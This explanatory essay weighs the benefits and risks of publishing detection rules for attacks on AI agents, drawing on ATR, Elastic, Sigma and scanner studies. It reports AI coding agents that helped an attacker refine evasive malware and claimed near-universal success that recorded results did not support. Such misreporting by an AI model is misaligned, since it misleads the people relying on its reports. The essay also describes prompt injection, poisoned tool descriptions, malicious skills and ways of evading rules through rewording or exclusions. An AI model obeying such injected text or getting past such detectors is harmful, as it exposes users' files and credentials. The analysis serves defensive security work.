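# Does publishing detection rules for attacks on AI agents help defenders more than attackers?

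## Detection rules for agent attacks and who can read them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads material, chooses a next step and carries it out with tools, for example by searching the web, opening files, sending email or running commands. Attackers exploit this by planting text or code where the agent will find it. Detection rules are written patterns and criteria that defenders use to flag an input, action or file as a likely attack.

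Some groups publish their full detection rules in packs that anyone can read and run. Many security vendors keep theirs private and show customers only the verdict. Publishing a rule protects companies that could not have written it themselves, but it also shows attackers what to avoid.

### How attacks reach an agent

Prompt injection is text placed in what an AI system reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions. It can work because a language model receives the user's request, web pages, tool descriptions and tool results as one stream of text, and has no dependable way to tell instructions from data. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's mail, and one message contains a paragraph instructing the agent to forward a file to a stranger. If the model treats that paragraph as part of its task, the agent sends the file.

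Tool poisoning can affect an agent before it calls any tool. The agent learns what its tools do from short descriptions, which often reach it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. An attacker who controls a tool can hide instructions to the model in that tool's description.

An agent skill is an add-on package of instructions, and often code, that an agent loads. Some agents, including OpenClaw, can run arbitrary shell commands through skills, according to *Update v8.19.15*, a list of new detection rules from the security company Elastic. A malicious skill can therefore do whatever its user's account can do. In April 2026 the Agent Threat Rules (ATR) project ran its open rule pack on 96,096 skills from public registries. It flagged 1.35% of them and confirmed 751 as malware, according to its README, which Socket's *agent-threat-rules*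 page reproduces. Nobody had labelled the whole collection beforehand, so the scan doesn't show how many malicious skills the rules missed.

### One rule, field by field

ATR rules are YAML documents, a plain-text format for structured data. The README on Socket includes an example rule for attempts to override an agent's standing instructions. Its main fields are these:

| Field | In the example | Function |
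|---|---|---|
| Identifier | ATR-2026-00001 | Gives year and serial number; a company's private rules carry the company's own prefix |
| Status | Stable | Engines must skip draft and deprecated rules unless the user opts in |
| Severity | High | One of five levels, from informational to critical |
| Scan target | Messages that pass between agent and tools over MCP | Keeps rules for tool traffic from running on skill files, and the reverse |
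| Detection condition | The message content, and a regular expression to match against it | Sets the input to inspect and the pattern to look for |
| References | Two OWASP risk lists and MITRE ATLAS | Ties the rule to public catalogues of risks and attack techniques |
| Test cases | One input that must trigger the rule, one that must not | Lets anyone check that the rule does what its author intended |

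A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. The one in the example matches a single stock phrase. The rule must not flag the harmless test input, even though it shares two words with the attack.

The project marks the example as illustrative, and it is less complete than a working rule. Under the format, a rule needs at least five test inputs of each kind to count as stable, and the example has one of each. The examples folder of Agent Governance Toolkit, Microsoft's open-source software for controlling agents, also contains a copy of some ATR rules. In that copy, the same identifier belongs to a rule with a different title and a much wider pattern, which combines ten verbs with thirteen nouns. So two public versions of what looks like one rule can differ a good deal in specificity, meaning how narrowly a rule describes one form of an attack.

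A complete ATR rule includes test cases, and each one that must trigger the rule is an example of an attack, so publishing the rule also publishes those examples. An ATR engine must also report the identifier and severity of every rule that matches. If the operator passes that report to whoever sent the input, the sender learns which rule caught it and can look it up.

Companies don't have to publish the rules they write in ATR's format, though. The reserved prefixes let them write private rules and run them on the same engine.

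### Text patterns, behaviour and plain-language criteria

The example above is a text-pattern rule, which matches particular words or strings. Such rules run quickly, need little compute and return the same answer every time, but they don't take context into account. Agent Threat Rules' *Research*, the project's page on its own limits, gives the example of a command to delete all records, which may be legitimate or malicious depending on whether the sender is entitled to give it. The project's Python engine handles only text-pattern rules. Agent Threat Rules' *pyATR* lists the engine's limitations, which include no detection of sequences, no analysis across several turns of a conversation and no language model to act as judge.

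A behaviour rule matches what an agent does, such as a tool call or its parameters, regardless of the wording that led to it. Elastic's rule on OpenClaw looks for suspicious processes that the agent starts on the machine. Another, in Elastic's *Update v8.19.27*, covers agent programs started with their permission checks bypassed. Microsoft's toolkit can apply such rules. The reference page *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* says it intercepts every tool call, resource access and message between agents, and evaluates each against policy before it goes through. Rewording an injected paragraph changes nothing that a behaviour rule inspects. To get past the rule, the attacker has to make the agent do something different that still achieves the theft or damage.

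A rule's title doesn't reliably show which kind of rule it is. One of the fifteen ATR rules in Microsoft's folder is against privilege escalation, an attempt to gain powers that the agent should not have. The rule searches the user's text for the names of system tools and commands, though its title suggests a behaviour rule. Because the pattern has no word boundaries, it can match parts of unrelated words, and the word "executive" appears to be enough to trigger it.

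The remaining kind of rule is a criterion written in ordinary language that a language model applies. A defender might ask the model whether a skill's instructions request more access than the stated purpose needs. Because the model evaluates meaning, it may still catch a paraphrase that slips past a regular expression. The check is slower and more expensive, however, and its answers can vary from run to run. The model must also read the attacker's text, so it is open to the same manipulation as the agent it protects. Publishing the criterion also reveals less, because two defenders who apply it through different models may get different verdicts, and an attacker who has read it still does not know how a given model will apply it.

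Working products combine several kinds of detection. Cisco's skill-scanner is an open-source tool that checks skills before an agent loads them. According to SourcePulse's directory entry *skill-scanner*, it uses pattern rules, data-flow analysis of the skill's code, a language model as judge and optional cloud services, then filters out false alarms. NVIDIA also offers a scanner, SkillSpector. Because no single engine catches every threat, the guide *AI Agent Skill Security Scanners* recommends running both, with SkillSpector for broad coverage of known vulnerabilities and MCP problems and Cisco's tool for semantic analysis.

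### Who writes the open rules, and who uses them

ATR has grown quickly. The copy in Microsoft's folder, from April 2026, puts the full set at 108 rules. Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules*, a trade-press article of 3 June, put it at more than 400. A later README from Agent Threat Rules, with measurements of 16 June, gives 652, of which 223 concern prompt injection. These counts are slightly imprecise, as the earlier README on Socket gives three different totals (421, 444 and 450).

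Automation explains much of the speed. According to the Agent Threat Rules website, a language model analyses a new attack and drafts a rule, then people review the draft and test its precision before adding it to the pack. Adam Lin, the project's maintainer, writes in a funding application titled *Agent Threat Rules* that he built the project alone in 60 days with an AI coding tool and checked every rule by hand.

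The number of rules in the pack is a poor measure of how well it protects users. In ATR's own measurements, recall (the share of attacks in a test set that a detector flags) ranges from nearly 100% to zero, depending on the test set. Users also don't all run every rule. Since version 3.5.0, the project has sorted its rules into lanes. The strictest lane, intended for automatic blocking, uses only stable rules backed by a second check. Its false-positive rate (the share of harmless items that a detector flags) is about 0.24% on a test of 65,000 samples. The default lane runs every rule except deprecated ones and flags about 9% of harmless items, so a company that blocks automatically has good reason to run fewer rules.

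Lin still governs ATR alone. He plans a nine-seat steering committee, which did not yet exist in late May 2026, and ties adding a second maintainer to sponsorship of $8,000 a month. The rules are under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use. FINOS's *Agent Threat Rules (ATR)*, an entry in a financial-industry reference work, lists the licence as Apache-2.0, but the project's own documents are the better authority. The project also sells support contracts, at a reference price of $20,000 to more than $200,000 a year, so its account of who uses the rules is partly marketing.

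That account lists four organisations: Microsoft, Cisco, the security company Gen Digital, and MISP, a platform on which security teams share information about threats. Adopters add themselves to the list without the maintainer's prior approval, and some of the claims are better supported than others. MISP's own catalogue included ATR in June 2026, with 336 entries, one for each rule. However, these entries are labels that analysts attach to incident reports, and they do not detect attacks. For Cisco, the project reports that a Cisco engineer submitted the first 34 rules and that the full pack followed on 22 April.

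Microsoft is the least clear case. The project says its format runs in production there and cites a merge of 287 rules with weekly updates, but the company's reviewers have been more reserved. In May, Lin, writing as eeee2345 (2026), offered in *examples*, a proposed change to Microsoft's toolkit, to build an import command for ATR rules into the core of the software. The reviewer praised the code but declined because the core should not depend on an outside project. Lin moved the command to the examples folder, and the reviewer accepted it on 18 May. Including the command as an optional example helps distribute the rules to customers, but it does not show that Microsoft itself relies on them.

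### Degrees of disclosure

Publishing the complete rule text discloses the most. A reader of ATR can see each rule's pattern, examples and severity, and can run all the rules on a laptop. The project also publishes what its rules miss, including 64 evasion techniques as of May 2026, and invites anyone who finds a way around a rule to file a public report. Reports of vulnerabilities in the engine or the rule collection, however, go through a confidential security advisory. Although ATR promotes its openness, its maintainer evidently wants to hear about some problems before the public does.

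A developer can also release a detector that people can run but can't usefully read. One example is Meta's Prompt Guard, a small model that classifies text as an attack or as harmless. Its weights are available for download but contain no readable list of forbidden phrases. An attacker can still test as many inputs as they like without Meta seeing them.

A vendor may disclose less by naming only the categories of attack that its product covers. The FINOS entry, for example, lists titles such as "Agent Memory Manipulation" and "Human Approval Fatigue Exploitation" without any patterns, although ATR's full text is easy to find with a search. A buyer can compare such a list with the risks that worry the business, but neither buyers nor attackers can tell from it how good the detection is.

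A vendor-held signature is a rule or model that the vendor keeps private, so outsiders see only its verdicts. For example, Azure Prompt Shield, Microsoft's commercial detector for prompt injection, takes a piece of text and returns a verdict, while the model stays with Microsoft. Attackers can still probe such a service by sending it inputs and observing the verdicts, but every probe passes through the vendor's computers, where the vendor can log it, charge for it or cut off the account. Attackers can test a downloadable detector in private even when its rule is secret, which they can't do with a hosted one. Being able to test in private probably matters more than being able to read the rule.

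These degrees apply to individual rules more than to whole products. Cisco's scanner, for example, combines public patterns with optional cloud services whose workings its users do not see. A public pack also does not reveal any particular company's defences. An attacker who has read all 652 ATR rules knows every rule a target could use from that pack, but the target may be running only the fifteen in Microsoft's folder, only the strict lane, or the whole pack plus private rules in the same format.

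### The comparison that decides the question

Publishing detection rules helps defenders more than attackers if the expected total harm from attacks on agents, across all users, is lower over a given period than it would be if the same rules stayed private.

Publishing a rule helps attackers to the extent that it reduces the effort they need to avoid the rule while still achieving the attack's aim. When an attacker reads a rule, rewords the attack and gets through, that counts against publication only if the attacker would otherwise have failed, given up or taken longer. If they would have found the same gap after an afternoon of probing, publication saved them an afternoon. The same test applies to defenders' gains. An open rule pack makes a firm safer if it would otherwise have had nothing, but not if the pack replaces an equally good commercial product.

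Publishing a rule could reduce the number of successful attacks and still increase the damage. The rule may stop thousands of crude attempts copied from the internet but, once public, help one skilled thief evade it and empty a company's credential store. The effect may also depend on the type of rule. A narrow text pattern shows attackers which words to change, while a behaviour rule may reveal only that the theft itself is being monitored.

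## The case for publishing the rules

The fullest case for publishing detection rules is Elastic's *Continued leadership in open and transparent security*, a blog post written after 2020. In it Elastic announced the release of every rule and signature its endpoint product uses to block attacks on Windows, macOS and Linux. An endpoint product is security software that runs on each laptop or server. Elastic had already published the rules for its SIEM, a system that collects an organisation's logs and searches them for signs of attack. Sharing rules was becoming normal among SIEM vendors, but endpoint vendors mostly kept their rules private, and Elastic hoped they would publish theirs too.

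### Elastic's argument

Elastic argues that secrecy does little to stop a motivated attacker, who can extract the rules from an installed copy of the product or work them out by trial and error. But secrecy does keep customers from reading the rules. Customers who can see what the product looks for can also see what it misses and fill the gaps that matter most to their business. Elastic's *The secret is out* compares such a customer to a guard who knows where the security cameras point and therefore which areas to check in person. Elastic's *Why the best kind of cybersecurity is Open Security* adds that customers can't verify and audit closed products as they can other parts of their systems.

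The company also says that it writes rules to keep working after attackers have read them. It targets techniques that attackers can't easily avoid, and it layers its protections so that an attacker who gets past one still faces others. This approach suits behaviour rules better than the rest of the release, which includes signatures in YARA, a widely used format for rules that match patterns in files and memory. Elastic concedes that an attacker can defeat a detection tied to a specific file by making a minor change.

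Elastic has a commercial interest in publishing its rules, because it sells the software that runs them. It accepts that competitors may copy the rules but expects its own advantage to grow anyway, partly because it considers its product the best place to run them. Such a company loses less by giving rules away than one whose main product is the rules. In 2025 Elastic still maintained both rule sets in public, with more than 2,300 rules between them. Its evidence that openness reduces harm is weak. *The secret is out* cites the rising number of data breaches as evidence against secrecy, but breaches can rise for many reasons, and public rules were spreading over the same years.

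Agent Threat Rules goes further and publishes a list of its rules' blind spots. Besides the trouble with context and long conversations described earlier, the list includes paraphrases, attacks in languages other than English, attacks on the connection itself and attacks nobody has seen yet. A company whose staff work in Spanish can learn from the list that it needs another detector, though an attacker can learn about the same gap. The project also reports its results on PINT, an outside test set of 850 samples. The rules' precision was 99.6%, meaning that almost everything they flagged was an attack, but their recall was 61.2%, so they missed nearly four attacks in ten.

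Publishing the rules could help defenders in four ways. More organisations could use them, outsiders could correct them, researchers could test them independently, and companies could adapt them to their own systems. The evidence is much better for some of these benefits than for others.

### Wider use

An open rule costs almost nothing to copy, so it can protect organisations that could not have written it themselves. Sigma, a public collection of rules for searching computer logs, is the best-documented example. SigmaHQ, the project that runs it, offers more than 3,000 rules and lists 26 products and projects that use or integrate them, including IBM's QRadar and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. ATR is on the list because its software can convert its rules to Sigma's format. A company could therefore run some agent rules in a log-search system it already owns.

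Virkud, Wang and Bates (2026), in *Credible Threat Detection?*, a study of how Sigma's contributors write and vet rules, note that commercial vendors often draw on crowdsourced rules. Security-as-a-service companies also use crowdsourced feeds to protect clients that have no security infrastructure of their own. People also use open rules in ways the rule writers didn't plan. *Sigma-Hunter* (2026) describes a language model for threat hunting that its developers trained and tested on examples built from 3,635 Sigma rules.

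However, copies of a rule don't stay current by themselves. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen (2026), in *Mining the YARA Ecosystem*, collected 8.4 million YARA rules from 1,853 public repositories. The median delay between a rule's first appearance and its adoption by another repository was 4.2 years, and the median repository had been inactive for 782 days. When the researchers ran public rules on real malware and harmless files, the rules raised many false alarms and missed much of the malware. The number of copies is therefore a poor measure of how many users a rule protects.

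Strong evidence shows that open rules spread widely, but none of these studies measures how many attacks the shared rules stopped. For agent rules, there is little evidence even of use, as ATR's list of adopters showed.

### Outside correction

Anyone who runs an open rule can report a fault in it. Virkud and colleagues found that the Sigma project continually revises its rules, especially to reduce false alarms that users report. SigmaHQ credits hundreds of contributors, including academic researchers. In *From Texts to Rules*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report that Sigma accepted all four new rules contributed by their system, which drafts rules from threat reports.

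It is harder to show that publication makes rules better than they would otherwise have been. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, traced the histories of 6,859 rules in Sigma, a community-run public collection, and in a public collection curated by Splunk, a log-search software company. In each collection, about 56% of rules had at least one change to their detection logic. The median time to the first change among these rules was 60 days in Sigma and 148 days in Splunk's collection.

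If outside users were finding faults, one would expect a quicker first revision. But Splunk developed its rules internally before opening the collection in December 2018, so the public record may omit early corrections. Both collections are also public, and a useful comparison would need private rules, which companies typically don't let researchers see.

Corrections to Sigma's rules narrow them more often than they widen them. When a rule raises too many false alarms, a maintainer can add an exclusion, a clause that stops the rule from firing in a stated circumstance. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and U (2026) examined 8,234 revisions made over nine years and found that contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. Dhananjeyan and U estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force three years after someone adds them. Exclusions lasted just as long on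 rules that were the collection's only defence against a technique.

Each exclusion may be sensible, because analysts stop paying attention to a rule that fires constantly. One from November 2021 dealt with false alarms in Aurora, a security product that runs Sigma rules. Outside use improved the rule in this case, but the change also added a circumstance in which the rule doesn't fire. The imbalance probably arises because users see false alarms but not missed attacks, so they complain often about rules that fire too much and rarely about rules that fail to fire. Virkud and colleagues also saw contributions from inexperienced people, and describe anecdotal cases in which community changes increased the risk of evasion.

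Elastic has tried to correct for this by paying people to look for misses. After a soft launch in December 2024, it announced a bounty for bypasses of its detection rules in a post dated 29 January 2025. The first round covered behaviour alerts on Windows and was due to run until 1 September. Researchers had to get an attacker's program running on a protected machine. A bypass that raised no alerts qualified for a medium reward, and one that raised only low-severity alerts qualified for a low one. Getting past one rule while another still fired didn't count as a full bypass, so the bounty tested the layers of detection together.

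Elastic's bounty did not cover bypasses that rely on exceptions written into the rules, and Elastic said it wanted to avoid submissions based solely on these public exceptions. This is a significant omission because exceptions are among the easiest gaps to find by reading a rule, and the bounty gave outsiders no financial reason to report them.

There is also no evidence that the bounty has led to many repairs. Elastic says its bug bounty programme has paid more than $600,000, but that figure covers every kind of vulnerability since 2017, and the company gave it when the rule bounty had barely begun. Outside reports can also be wrong. Responding to a blog post about an alleged flaw in its endpoint product, Elastic said that a researcher had claimed to bypass its behaviour rules but that its staff could not reproduce the result. Elastic was judging a complaint about its own product, though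 it did ask for reproducible evidence.

Sigma is good evidence that outsiders will correct open rules when a project has many users and active maintainers. It is weaker evidence for ATR, which still has one maintainer. The YARA study shows what happens without that upkeep. Ten authors accounted for 80% of rule adoption, so correction depended on a few people even in a very large public collection.

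### Independent testing

Researchers can download open scanners, run them on labelled attacks and publish the results without the vendor's cooperation. Two 2026 studies did this for agent security, and both found that the scanners missed most attacks in the configurations they tested.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Cisco's open mcp-scanner, which checks the descriptions of MCP tools before an agent uses them. The researchers took 31 real third-party tool servers and altered their code to imitate compromised packages. They then ran an agent with the original or altered tools and recorded what happened. Cisco's scanner examined the tool lists from 1,907 sessions. The published rates cover 1,871 of these because the researchers removed ambiguous cases and a few others.

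An attack took effect in 731 of the 1,871 sessions. The scanner flagged 116 of those, a recall of 15.9%, and 16.3% of the other 1,140, so a warning was no more likely in a session with a successful attack than in one without. Some of the apparent false positives may have been correct warnings, however, because the 1,140 sessions include some in which a tampered tool was present but the attack never took effect.

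The researchers also ran only the scanner's local text-pattern rules, without its optional language-model analysis, so these results don't describe the full product. Five of the six authors work at Amazon Web Services, and their paper presents detectors that perform far better on the same sessions. Three of these caught between 92% and 98% of the attacks, but they were trained on other sessions from the same collection and received data on what the agent's tools did on the machine, while Cisco's scanner received only the tool list.

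*Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test for agent skills. It combines 13 public sources and, after the removal of duplicates and conflicting labels, contains 9,740 skills, of which 7,505 are malicious and 2,235 harmless. Its main comparison of off-the-shelf scanners used 839 malicious and 545 harmless skills from this collection. The results below come from both studies.

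| Scanner and configuration | Items tested | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco mcp-scanner, local text patterns only | 1,871 agent sessions | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Cisco skill scanner, local analysis | 1,384 skills | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector, language model off | 1,384 skills | 0% | 0.55% |
| SkillFortify, offline | 1,384 skills | 25.3% | 49.9% |

The skill scanners read only each skill's main instruction text, so they miss any attack hidden in an accompanying script. Most of the malicious skills in the test came from SkillHarm, a collection of skills into which other researchers had inserted attacks. ATR's published benchmark supplied 455 of the 545 harmless skills, so the false-positive rates largely measure how the scanners treat one project's examples. Even so, by publishing its test data, ATR gave Wang and colleagues most of the harmless skills they needed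 for this comparison.

Neither study measures what attackers gain from reading rules. King and colleagues don't report tuning their attacks against Cisco's scanner, and Wang and colleagues used skills that others had already collected. The low recall figures show how much these configurations miss before an attacker makes any special effort to evade them.

Buyers can still learn a lot from this test. The buying guide recommends running Cisco's skill scanner and SkillSpector together for broader coverage. On this test, in these configurations, adding SkillSpector would not have raised Cisco's 2.5% recall. A buyer who wants fast local scanning with no language model should plan on other protection, and one considering the full products should ask for results with the language model switched on.

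The false-positive rates matter just as much. SkillFortify caught ten times as many malicious skills as Cisco's scanner, but it also flagged half of the harmless ones. A company that used it to block installations automatically would soon have many employees asking for exemptions, and whoever reviewed the requests might get used to approving them.

### What outside tests of closed products leave out

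Defenders of closed products can fairly reply that tests like these don't require access to the rules. A researcher can send the same skills to a commercial scanner, record its verdicts and calculate its recall and false-positive rate. Every figure in the table comes from verdicts alone, so a vendor that let researchers test its product freely could provide those numbers while keeping its rules private.

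Testers who can read a scanner's rules can better explain its results. King and colleagues found two reasons for the mcp-scanner's low recall. First, one of its rules depends on particular phrases from published attacks, so it missed instructions that had the same purpose but different wording. Second, 52 of the 82 malicious alterations left the tool list unchanged and altered only what the tool did when called. A scanner that reads only the tool list can't detect those, however many rules it has.

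Better rules might catch more of the reworded instructions, but a company worried about tools whose code has changed needs software that watches what those tools do. For most of the 82 alterations, a bigger rule pack would have been a waste of money. Someone who saw only the verdicts might still reasonably conclude that the scanner needed one, because it had missed 615 successful attacks.

A closed vendor could supply part of this explanation without publishing its rules. If it stated that its scanner reads only tool descriptions, a tester could work out that the scanner could not have caught the 52 unchanged lists. A tester could also try many phrasings and infer that the scanner was matching particular words. But that takes far more work than reading the pattern, and the inference might be wrong, because a narrow pattern, an exclusion, a severity threshold and a disabled rule all produce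 the same verdict.

Reading the rules also reveals faults that no one has thought to test for. Dhananjeyan and U classified the exclusions in Sigma from their text alone, and found that an attacker with no special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of those that refer to a file's location or name. A tester without the rules would have to guess what each rule exempted. Attackers can do the same analysis, so defenders benefit only if they act on the results.

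A buyer who can inspect the rules can also check whether a good test score comes from rules written to fit the test. If a rule contains a distinctive phrase from a public benchmark, its perfect score on that benchmark is little evidence that it will catch other attacks. With a closed product, the best substitute is to test it on attacks the vendor has never seen, which someone has to build and keep secret.

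### Adaptation to local systems

A rule that works well in one company may be useless in another, because ordinary activity differs so much between them. Dhananjeyan and U cite measurements from one security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts corresponded to real attacks. Another 49% correctly matched the activity the rules were written to detect, but that activity had a legitimate business reason.

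AI agents make this problem worse for rules written before agents were common. King and colleagues tested the default rules of Falco, an open-source program that watches activity on Linux machines, using those that their recordings could support. In every session, at least one rule fired, whether or not there was an attack. The default rules are written for long-running servers, where a program that opens a command shell or writes a hidden temporary file is suspicious. The coding agent in the study does both as part of its normal work.

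Because Falco's rules are public, the researchers could see which ones caused the trouble and which might still be useful. A rule about network connections to unusual ports fired in 13.4% of malicious sessions and 4.6% of harmless ones. A company that runs coding agents could switch off the noisiest rules on the machines that run them and tune the port rule. King and colleagues didn't test such a tuned set, so their study doesn't show how much safer the company would be.

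Customers of closed products can adapt them too, usually by setting the product to ignore a certain program or type of alert, but they can't see what else they are suppressing. Someone who silences an alert about a backup program may also silence the only rule that would detect an attacker misusing that program. If they could read the rule, they could write a narrower exception.

There is little direct evidence of how often companies make such changes or whether they make them well. Virkud and colleagues found that rules that moved between Sigma and commercial SIEM products differed across platforms, which shows that vendors adapt what they copy. The changes individual companies make mostly stay private.

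That privacy also helps defenders who remove exclusions they don't need. Public rules accumulate exclusions for software that many of their users don't run. A company that has never installed the backup program can delete the exclusion from its own copy, and an attacker who planned around the public version would then trigger the alert.

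## The case for keeping the rules secret

Most endpoint vendors keep their rules closed, chiefly because an attacker who can read a rule can plan around it. *Reverse Engineering of Network Signatures*, a 2005 paper on systems that watch network traffic for attacks, says commercial vendors withhold their signatures for this reason and because someone who knows the signatures can swamp the system with alarms by sending harmless traffic that triggers them. People who favour open rules also accept that publishing them carries a danger. SoCal Linux Expo's *Exposed Detection Rules*, the abstract of a talk for open-source developers, warns that public rules can give attackers a "roadmap" around defences.

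Some researchers who break into closed rule sets hold back part of what they find. Robert Graham, who showed in 2007 how to extract a vendor's encrypted signatures, kept his decryption tools private because he didn't want to make extraction easy for others, according to Dark Reading's *Black Hat*. *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (Chester, 2026) describes extracting the rules of a major endpoint product but leaves out the decryption keys and the full rules. Both researchers evidently think it matters how many people can read the rules, though neither thinks secrecy is enough to protect a product.

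*Decrypting and Abusing Predefined BIOCs in Palo Alto Cortex XDR*, by the security company InfoGuard, describes open rules as a trade-off because less-skilled attackers can inspect them too. A skilled team can often recover closed rules, so secrecy mostly hides them from attackers who lack the skill or time to do so. If these attackers are most of the ones a company faces, secrecy could still prevent a lot of harm.

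Publishing a rule can do harm in three ways. It lets attackers test their attacks against the rule in private, shows them which attacks it misses, and can reveal a flaw that nobody has patched yet.

### Testing in private

An attacker who has a text-pattern rule can run it on a laptop and revise an attack until the rule no longer fires, without anyone else seeing the failed attempts. A vendor that hosts its detector sees every failed probe and can use it to improve the detector before the attacker finds an attack that works.

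Sophos's *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes an attacker whose failed attempts to evade detection exposed their test lab. The attacker had set up one virtual machine with Sophos's endpoint product and another with CrowdStrike's, and used AI coding agents to help write malware and revise it after each test. The Sophos copy ran under a customer's account and raised alerts about files in a test folder. Sophos's analysts followed the alerts to nearly 80 modules that tested more than 70 evasion techniques.

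The attacker apparently worked from the products' reactions and published research, without having the rules. The AI agents reported almost universal success after many revisions, but Sophos says the recorded test results don't necessarily support that, so the case gives no reliable evasion rate. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) says the same operator used the output to deploy ransomware and steal data after the discovery in May 2026. Still, Sophos got to study the tools, a warning it would not have had if the attacker had tested against public rules on a disconnected machine.

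Criminals also pay to test malware before they attack, which shows that they value such testing. In May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized four websites that sold services for hiding malware from antivirus programs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* reports that customers used the sites to test malware against real antivirus tools. The trade also shows that secret rules don't prevent such testing once criminals can get the product.

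A hosted detector loses the most when attackers can test in private, because its owner can otherwise make testing expensive. Suppose each new version of an attack has a 2% chance of getting past a hosted filter, and each failure carries a 10% chance that the vendor closes the account. The attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 17%.

On average, the attacker would use about six accounts for each success. If the vendor closed accounts after half of all failures, each account's chance of success would fall to about 4%, and the attacker would need about 25 accounts. With an exact copy of the filter, the attacker could make all the failed attempts on their own computer and send the vendor only the version that works.

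These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that neither side learns from a failure, though in practice both do. The vendor's advantage also depends on accounts being hard to replace. If anyone can open a free account in a minute, closing accounts achieves little, though the vendor still sees the failed attempts.

AI laboratories already run some safeguards in a way that lets them learn from failures. Anthropic uses classifiers that block dangerous requests in real time, and runs more powerful ones outside the live exchange to look for jailbreak attempts, which are prompts meant to get a model past its safeguards. When it first deployed these protections with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic expected them to be imperfect and hoped to "rapidly learn, iterate, and debug". Jailbreaks come from the user, while prompt injection usually comes from material the agent reads, but the operators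 of a hosted injection filter can learn from failed attempts in the same way. They have fewer failures to learn from if attackers can use published rules to rehearse offline.

### Gaps that readers can see

The text of a rule shows what the rule ignores as well as what it catches. InfoGuard found a serious example in Cortex XDR, an endpoint product from Palo Alto Networks. A client had hired InfoGuard to test its systems by attacking them, and the team noticed that Cortex now caught techniques it used to miss. The console gave little detail about what had triggered the alerts, so the team decrypted the behaviour rules stored on the machine.

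One exception in those rules exempted a program from about half of the behavioural detections, and an attacker could easily meet its condition. InfoGuard, which had the full rule text, used the exception to steal credentials by a well-known method without triggering an alert. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate. The exception affected only the behaviour rules, not the product's other layers, according to VPN Central's *Researchers decrypt Palo Alto Cortex XDR BIOC rules*.

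An attacker who saw only verdicts would have struggled to find this gap. Rewording an attack is an obvious thing to try, but few people would guess the exact circumstance a vendor had exempted for its own reasons. Secrecy therefore probably protects exceptions better than it protects patterns, and publishing a collection with many exclusions, such as Sigma, gives up that protection.

InfoGuard reported the problem on 28 July 2025. Palo Alto asked for more time than InfoGuard's usual 90 days and released a fix in February 2026. If the rules had been public, any attacker could have used the exception during those roughly seven months.

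Supporters of openness can answer that if customers had been able to read the exception, it might not have lasted until July 2025, because someone would probably have complained that it switched off half the behaviour rules. Both arguments are plausible, and this one case can't show which effect is larger.

### Rules that reveal an unpatched flaw

Security vendors sometimes write a detection rule for a flaw before the maker of the affected software has fixed it. The rule has to describe attacks on the flaw well enough to recognise them, so a reader may be able to work out where the flaw is.

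TippingPoint sold intrusion prevention systems, which inspect network traffic and block attacks. Its Zero Day Initiative bought undisclosed software flaws from outside researchers, and TippingPoint then sent its customers encrypted signatures, called filters, to protect them until a patch arrived. In a Black Hat conference presentation, *A Simpler Way of Finding 0day*, Graham and Maynor (2007) showed that an attacker could decrypt the filters and use them to find undisclosed flaws.

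By Graham and Maynor's dates for three flaws, TippingPoint shipped its filter about eight months before Microsoft patched Internet Explorer, nine and a half months before Apple patched QuickTime, and nearly four months before Kaspersky patched its antivirus engine. In each case, anyone who could read the filter had that long to attack people who didn't own a TippingPoint device.

Graham and Maynor's main example is another QuickTime flaw, which a researcher used to win a hacking contest in April 2007. TippingPoint offered a $10,000 prize and later shipped a signature for the flaw. The decrypted signature contained a few distinctive terms, and a web search for them led to the faulty part of QuickTime. The signature also depended on details of the winning attack, so a trivial change to the attack would have evaded it. Graham and Maynor had the signature's full text, and they don't report how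 often an altered attack got through.

Graham told Dark Reading that at least two hacking groups had already written attacks based on that signature, but his word is the only evidence for this. He wrote in Errata Security's *ICYMI* (2012) that the FBI tried to have the talk cancelled on national security grounds. He added in the same post that TippingPoint's signatures held less detail about flaws than an attacker might hope for, but often enough for a skilled one.

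3Com took the filters out of its regular updates. iTnews' *Black hat IPS reverse engineering poses 'serious threat'* dates this to 22 May 2007 and says that afterwards only customers who were verified by 3Com and signed a strict non-disclosure agreement could get the filters. Dark Reading puts the withdrawal later, in the weeks before the talk, and calls it temporary. It says TippingPoint then improved how the filters were stored and delivered and let customers opt in to receive them. Terri Forslof, who managed TippingPoint's security response, maintained that early filters did customers more good than harm. She also said attackers could reverse engineer any product containing such filters.

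The TippingPoint case shows that publishing a rule for an unpatched flaw can be dangerous, but also that encrypting the rule may not keep it secret. Graham and Maynor concluded that openness was less of a disadvantage for Snort, a network detection program with public rules, than critics had claimed, because attackers could also read the rules of its closed competitors.

But few detection rules carry this danger. Graham and Maynor also looked at antivirus signatures and found nothing useful to an attacker looking for new flaws, because those signatures only identify known malware. An agent rule that matches a stock injection phrase is similar, since the phrase is already circulating. A rule for an unpatched flaw in a particular MCP server is much more like a TippingPoint filter, and publishing it before the patch could put every user of that server at risk.

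A more accurate detection rule can reveal more about how to exploit a flaw. McAfee's network product described attacks in a more precise format than ordinary text patterns. Graham and Maynor thought this made its detection more accurate, but it also gave readers of the rules better instructions for triggering the flaws. A vendor that makes a rule more precise therefore has more reason to keep it private until the patch is out.

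### Secrecy in products that attackers can install

TippingPoint's encryption failed because the company shipped the decryption key inside each update. Hiding the key more carefully would only have slowed attackers down, because a product that applies rules on a customer's machine has to read them there, and someone who controls the machine can study how it does so. Graham and Maynor recommended that vendors compile the rules before shipping them, which would make them much harder, though not impossible, to read.

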